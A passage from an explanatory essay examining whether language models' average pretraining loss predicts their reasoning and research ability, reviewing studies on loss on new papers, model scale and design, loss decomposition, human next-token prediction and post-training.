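One comparison bears directly on average pretraining loss. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same pretrained base model and differ only in post-training. On 40 earlier papers, the median number of bits needed to find the general direction fell from 100.6 for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. Both models have the same pretraining loss, so it couldn't have indicated this improvement. Part of the improvement may come from GLM 5.3 being better at asking questions, which is also a useful research skill.

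### Loss on newly posted papers

A few projects track loss on text that is too new for any model to have seen. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores pretrained models on recent papers, code and news, typically from the previous week or two. It reports how far each model could compress the text, which converts directly into loss in bits per byte. These four models are of similar size and run from oldest to newest:

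| Model | Mathematics papers | Computer science papers | Biology preprints | BBC news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.633 | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.539 | 0.621 | 0.546 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.555 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.513 | 0.576 | 0.534 | 0.698 |

Loss on new scientific papers has clearly fallen, and memorization can't be the reason. From Llama 3.1 to Qwen3.5, loss fell by 5% on mathematics but rose by 8% on news, so an average over all kinds of text would have hidden part of the progress on science.

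Very little of this progress can come from better prediction of the papers' findings. Qwen3.5 needs about 3,600 fewer bits than Llama 2 to encode 32,000 characters of a computer science paper. GLM 5.3 needed about 102 bits to encode the central idea of a deep learning paper. Even if such an idea took Llama 2 102 bits and Qwen3.5 none, that would explain only 3% of the difference. Llama 2 might well need several times as many bits for the idea, but most of the improvement must still come from better prediction of notation, standard arguments and phrasing.

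Newer models also have an advantage because their training data ends closer to the date of the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) measured how well models compressed Wikipedia text from different months. The original LLaMA and Llama 2 did about equally well until early 2020. LLaMA then got worse quickly, while Llama 2 held up until September 2022, when its training data ended. A newer model may therefore do better on recent papers simply because it was trained on more recent text.

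Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, studied an extreme time gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931 and measured its loss on *New York Times* descriptions of historical events from different decades. Almost all of modern science is new to such a model. But the language has also changed since 1930, so the model's loss on a plain description of a later discovery would again depend on both the finding and the wording. Pairs of true and false versions, as in BrainBench, would avoid most of that problem.

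Loss on a new paper can still carry some information about its content. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) used loss from language models, together with other features, to rank the theorems within a paper. On 3,150 papers posted after the models' release, a ranking formula fitted to older papers scored 0.587, almost as high as the 0.590 for a formula fitted to the new papers themselves. The models could not have memorized the new papers, so memory does not explain the formula's performance on them.

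New papers are also becoming a less independent test, because language models help to write them. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) states its main estimate in its title, and cites an earlier estimate that at least 10% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with a language model. Such text is probably easier for models to predict, whatever the paper discovered.

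## Whether models with lower average loss are better at reasoning and research

Better prediction of scientific findings hardly lowers the average loss. A model with a lower loss could still be better at research if something else improves both, just as children with bigger feet usually read better because they are older. One can check this by comparing many models' losses with their scores on reasoning tests.

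### Models that differ only in scale

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 tasks, including trivia, common sense, exam questions and school mathematics.

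On a plot of task score against training loss, the points from all three models lay on the same curve. On trivia questions, for example, models of different sizes with a loss of 2.0 did equally well, even though the smaller model needed more training text to reach that loss. The correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.99 for trivia to −0.83 for a Chinese translation of GSM8K, the test of school math problems. Strong correlations aren't surprising, because loss falls and scores rise throughout training, so the agreement between models of different sizes is better evidence that loss predicts scores.

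The average loss over English and Chinese text predicted scores on the Chinese tasks about as well as on the English ones, even though only a fifth of the training text was Chinese. So the average can track ability on a minority of the text, as long as the model improves on all of the text together.

On the four hardest tasks, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. A threshold like this, if known in advance, would make claims about emerging abilities testable, but Du and colleagues found it only afterwards, and it applies only to their training mix and tokenizer. Anyone extrapolating from the scores of models with losses above 2.2 would have predicted no progress.

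Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The results matched the earlier ones on the eight easier tasks, but none of these models scored much above chance on the four hardest. The evidence that loss predicts mathematical ability regardless of model size therefore comes from only three training runs.

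Sardana and colleagues also gave their 47 models nearly 30 tests. The average score followed the loss closely, even though the models were trained on anywhere from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The lower the loss already was, the more a further reduction raised the score. One would expect this from Gwern's essay, but another explanation is that weak models can only guess on many of the tests, so early reductions in loss can't raise those scores. The relationship was less consistent within single categories of test, which suggests that a particular ability, such as research, is harder to infer from loss than an average over many abilities.

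Loss on relevant text may be a better guide than average loss. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used cheaper Pythia models to predict how the most expensive one would do on 128 GSM8K problems. They measured the pass rate, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and tried three predictors: compute, model size together with training tokens, and the probability that a model gives to reference solutions. For the last of these they fitted

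−ln(pass rate) = ξ + K (−ln P)^κ

where P is the average probability of the reference solutions and ξ, K and κ are constants that depend on k. All three predictors did about equally well. But the constants for compute, and for size and tokens, settled down only once the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute. The constants for the reference solutions were stable even when the largest model in the fit had 100,000 times less compute than the target.

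Average loss wasn't among the predictors, although it can be calculated from model size and training tokens with the Chinchilla formula. P also mostly measures progress on the easiest solutions. If two solutions have total losses of 20 and 60 nats, their average probability corresponds to a loss of 20.7 nats, and cutting the loss on the harder solution from 60 to 40 would leave that figure at 20.7.

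None of these tests resembles research. A GSM8K problem takes a few steps of arithmetic, and its answer is already known.

### Models that differ in design

Du and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. In other experiments, most of them later, some models with different architectures had the same loss but different reasoning ability.

Many leading models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. The model can store a lot in its total parameters while using only a small part of them, the active parameters, on each token.

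Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. They varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and the number used per token from 2 to 16. Adding experts lowered training and validation loss and improved scores on trivia and common sense, but scores on GSM8K improved up to a point and then got worse.

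The loss on the correct GSM8K answers followed the same pattern, rising while the average loss was still falling. The model seems to have improved on average while getting worse on the tokens that matter, which was the earlier worry about contributions that cancel. This seems to have happened on elementary mathematics, even with plenty of mathematics in the training data.

Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs more computation per token than recall does. Reasoning may also need more training per parameter. If a model uses 2 of 8 experts per token and the router spreads the work evenly, each expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion training tokens. With 2 of 256, each processes only about 1 billion, which may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a general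 method.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems and, separately, taking the most common of 128 answers. Both raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. The main limitation is that the amount of training text was fixed. They expect that with more text, models with more experts might do well at reasoning again.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a more mixed result for the same type of model. On several tasks, including tests of world knowledge, the error rate depended only on the loss, regardless of what fraction of its parameters a model used. On other tasks, models that used a smaller fraction did worse than models with a similar loss that used a larger one. Nakamura and colleagues also cite the developers of GLM-4.5, who found that models with identical training loss can differ markedly in reasoning.

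Looped models, which run the same layers several times, show the opposite effect. Four layers repeated six times give as many processing steps as 24 separate layers, with about a sixth as many layer parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that looped models reason better than ordinary ones with the same perplexity. On small tests that isolate single elements of reasoning, they matched or beat ordinary models with several times as many parameters.

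Stacking is a related method in which developers start with a shallow model and duplicate some of its layers during training. According to *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024), it speeds up pretraining by 25% to 40% and also improves reasoning.

Two models can easily have the same average loss despite such differences. Suppose that 10% of tokens depend on recalling a fact and 1% on several steps of inference. If a looped model's loss is 0.1 nats higher than the other model's on the factual tokens and 1 nat lower on the inference tokens, each difference changes the average by 0.01 nats and the two cancel.

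*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* leaves open why looping favours reasoning. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) proposes an explanation based on how the two designs learn. In its experiments, the ordinary model stopped improving after it learned simple patterns, while the looped model went on to learn complex ones. If the same holds in large language models, looping would help most with the difficult material that models learn late and that barely affects average loss.

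A change to the training data can also affect loss and reasoning differently. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on 164 million tokens of moving patterns, which were produced by random rules on a 12-by-12 grid and contained no language. They then pretrained the models as usual. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the extra first stage lowered the final perplexity by about 4% to 5%, which is a drop in loss of 0.04 to 0.05 nats.

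| Test, after fine-tuning | Ordinary training (%) | Patterns first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 32 attempts | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| BigBench-Lite (mixed reasoning), 4 attempts | 25.9 | 36.5 |

Similar reductions in loss came with gains of 1.3 points on one test and 10.6 on the other. These aren't strictly comparable, because the models were trained on mathematical web pages before GSM8K and on general web pages before BigBench-Lite. Still, no one could have predicted the gains from the change in perplexity.

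### Rising loss with rising scores

When a model trains on the same text many times, its loss and accuracy can even rise together. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly study models that fill in masked words in any order. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary language model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss eventually began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

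This happens because these tests take the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, so only the differences between options matter. Suppose the loss on the right answer rises from 10 to 12 nats while the loss on the wrong one rises from 11 to 15. The model now predicts both less well, but the gap between them has grown from 1 nat to 3. If these are the only two options, the relative probability of the right one rises from 73% to 95%.

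Ni and colleagues measured this pattern. They think repetition makes a model overconfident about some stretches of text, which raises the loss a lot wherever the model is wrong. For example, a model that lowers the probability of an unexpected surname from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 nats to the total loss, but this mistake doesn't affect its answer to a physics question.

BrainBench has the same property, since it also compares the losses of two texts. Writing a solution is different, because one overconfident mistake can ruin it. Ni and colleagues suspect that most such mistakes fall on unimportant tokens, and their models' performance on programming tests got worse much later than their validation loss did. But few developers repeat their whole training set 64 times, as this experiment did, so the result is weak evidence against using average loss in ordinary pretraining.

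The same study compared models trained on three quality grades of web text. Test scores improved with text quality, but the model trained on the medium grade had the lowest validation loss. Perhaps the validation set, which consisted of ordinary web pages, most resembled the medium grade.

### Splitting the loss into ranks and probabilities

An overconfident model may still rank the possible next tokens sensibly. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law*, split average loss into a part that depends only on this ranking and two parts that also depend on the probabilities.

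Let e be the number of tokens that a model rates above the correct one, so e = 0 when the correct token comes first. p_e is the share of positions in the text with that value of e. Q_e is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the correct token at those positions. C is the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e = Q_e/C. The average loss is then exactly

L = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e/q_e) − ln C

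Yan and colleagues call the first term error-entropy and the second self-alignment. The last one measures confidence.

Suppose a model ranks the correct token first 60% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.8, and second 40% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.1. Error-entropy is then 0.673 nats, self-alignment is 0.277 and the confidence term is 0.105. They sum to an average loss of 1.055 nats.

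Yan and colleagues calculated these terms for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families and tested how well each followed a power law in model size. The table gives R² for all the models together:

| Text | Average loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Web pages | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

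They conclude that error-entropy is the only part that really scales. However, it fits a power law only slightly better than the average loss does, and within the Qwen family self-alignment also fit one quite well, with R² between 0.85 and 0.95.

Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models, but its share falls as models grow. Differences in loss between large models may therefore depend less on how well they rank the right token, and more on how they assign probabilities, than differences between small models do. If ranking matters more for reasoning, average loss would become a worse indicator of reasoning ability just as models become good enough to do research. This is a guess, because the main experiments don't compare any of the three terms of the loss with scores on reasoning tests.

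A model that always ranked the correct token second would have an error-entropy of zero, the best possible value, because the correct token's rank would never vary. Error-entropy is also still an average over all tokens, so in the 60–40 example, moving 1 token in 50,000 from second place to first would lower it by only 0.000008 nats.

### How well people predict the next token

People can do research, so their loss is a useful comparison. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a game in which players read a web page one token at a time and guess each one before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses.

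| Predictor | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| People, on average | 29% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and were right 26% to 32% of the time.

Some of this gap comes from how tokenizers split text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. People may find fragments of words confusing, or the whole words may include fewer of the rare names that models have learned.

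Accuracy is not the same as loss, and people can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. So in a second game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. They chose one of 11 percentages, from 1% to 99%, to show how likely they thought each candidate was.

Answers like these are enough to calculate the probability a person gives the real token. If someone considers one alternative half as likely as the real token and another a quarter as likely, and there are no others, they give the real token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers used GPT-2's own probabilities to choose which alternatives to ask about and to correct for the ones they left out.

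By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than the small GPT-2 model. The estimate is rough because it uses only 120 tokens. The method also tends to understate the loss of anyone whose expectations differ a lot from GPT-2's. But some players found the scoring hard to understand, and most people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, both of which make people look worse at prediction than they are. The first game had a clear result and doesn't have these problems.

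The study also casts doubt on an older claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Other researchers got the human figure by fitting a curve to the results of much weaker models and extending it far beyond those results.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may beat people at next-token prediction partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor could still be poor at planning. This fits the fact that a model needs a probability for every plausible continuation to predict a web page well, while a person needs only one continuation to write a sensible paragraph.

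Some of the players in both games were staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They could do research and GPT-Neo-125M couldn't, although it was much better at the game. A low loss is therefore not necessary for research ability, and a loss below the human level isn't sufficient. This is consistent with the Direct Approach, which treats a loss close to the irreducible floor as sufficient for research ability but not necessary. The result does, however, rule out using human loss as a milestone.

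### What post-training adds

All the leading models go through post-training, which can greatly change their abilities but doesn't change their recorded pretraining loss. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 100 small models on educational web pages, continued the pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuned the models on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning.

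Qi and colleagues found that perplexity did not consistently predict accuracy among the post-trained models, mainly because those models were miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct solution in any wording, so a model can learn to put nearly all its probability on one way of writing it. It then solves more problems but is bad at predicting solutions it didn't write. They don't give a correlation for perplexity, but scores from a separate model that grades written solutions predicted accuracy better, with correlations of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks.

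Their results also allow a rough comparison with loss before post-training. The losses below are estimates from the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to different text. All four models then went through the same continued pretraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematics, and the same post-training.

| Base model | Estimated pretraining loss (nats) | Mathematics, fine-tuned (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
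|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 2.37 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 2.27 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 2.24 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 2.18 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

From the top row to the third, the estimated loss falls by 0.13 nats and accuracy hardly changes. From the third row to the last, the loss falls by only another 0.06 nats, but accuracy nearly doubles. This could be a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found, or a larger model may need to train on a certain amount of text before its size improves accuracy. Either way, the model with the lowest estimated loss is also the best, so pretraining loss is somewhat useful here, but it is a poor guide to how much better one model will be than another.

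Training between pretraining and fine-tuning matters at least as much. A model with 1 billion parameters that was pretrained on web pages and then fine-tuned scored 6% on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. With 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of web text added before fine-tuning, it scored 21%. Continued training on mathematics also made models slightly worse at general tests of prediction, because they forgot some of what they had learned.

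Reinforcement learning then added 4 to 6 points to the score of each model in the table. Qi and colleagues think it mostly made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce occasionally. Without the mathematical text, reinforcement learning could even lower the scores. These models were tiny by current standards and trained briefly, so the result may not hold for the large runs behind today's reasoning models, but it suggests that the benefit of post-training depends on what a model learned beforehand.

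According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of about a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and much of the progress between those models came from that increase. The large gains in reasoning that followed, in models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5, came from reinforcement learning added after pretraining.

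Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives feedback on whether its answer was right, and that feedback contains at most 1 bit. It contains less if the outcome was predictable, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.47 bits per attempt on average. On tasks that take a million tokens, the rate drops to less than a millionth of a bit per token.

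So little information could improve reasoning so much because, as the essay points out, the value of information depends on what it is about. The result of an attempted proof is always relevant to proving things, whereas most of the bits in a hasty forum comment concern its exact wording. Average pretraining loss weights every bit equally.

The essay also suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep ability in the areas developers train on but less breadth than pretraining does. If so, pretraining loss might remain a better indicator of general knowledge than of research ability in fields developers have targeted, such as mathematics.

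### Research ability today

AI systems now do real research, so one could in principle test average loss against the ability itself. OpenAI has announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

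In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents it uses for its own research completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A model's average pretraining loss is a single number, so it can't show this variation.

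A working indicator would be valuable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist sees this acceleration as a source of new dangers, and wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

Much of the recent progress comes from post-training and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Pretraining loss doesn't capture either; it measures how well a model immediately predicts each token of existing text. For the answer "890" in the competition problem, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns immediately, but the probability it assigns after working through the problem is more relevant to research.

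Pretraining still matters, however. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This makes sense, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly without first writing out its reasoning. A model that can do more of a proof without writing it down can also take longer steps when it does write. But better pretraining can mean better data or a better design as well as lower loss, so the finding doesn't establish that average loss is the right way to measure that improvement.

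No developer seems to have published the pretraining losses of a series of models alongside a measure of their research ability. Comparing models from different companies wouldn't replace this data, because the models differ in tokenizer, design, data and post-training, and for most leading models, outsiders can't get the probabilities needed to calculate a loss.

Outsiders could do much of the work with open-weight models. They could measure several base models' losses in bits per byte on papers newer than any of the training data, give every model the same post-training, and test them all on research tasks. Pairs of base models with equal loss but different training mixes would be especially informative. If the two models in each pair did equally well at research, average loss would be a much better indicator of research ability than the experiments with experts and looped layers suggest.
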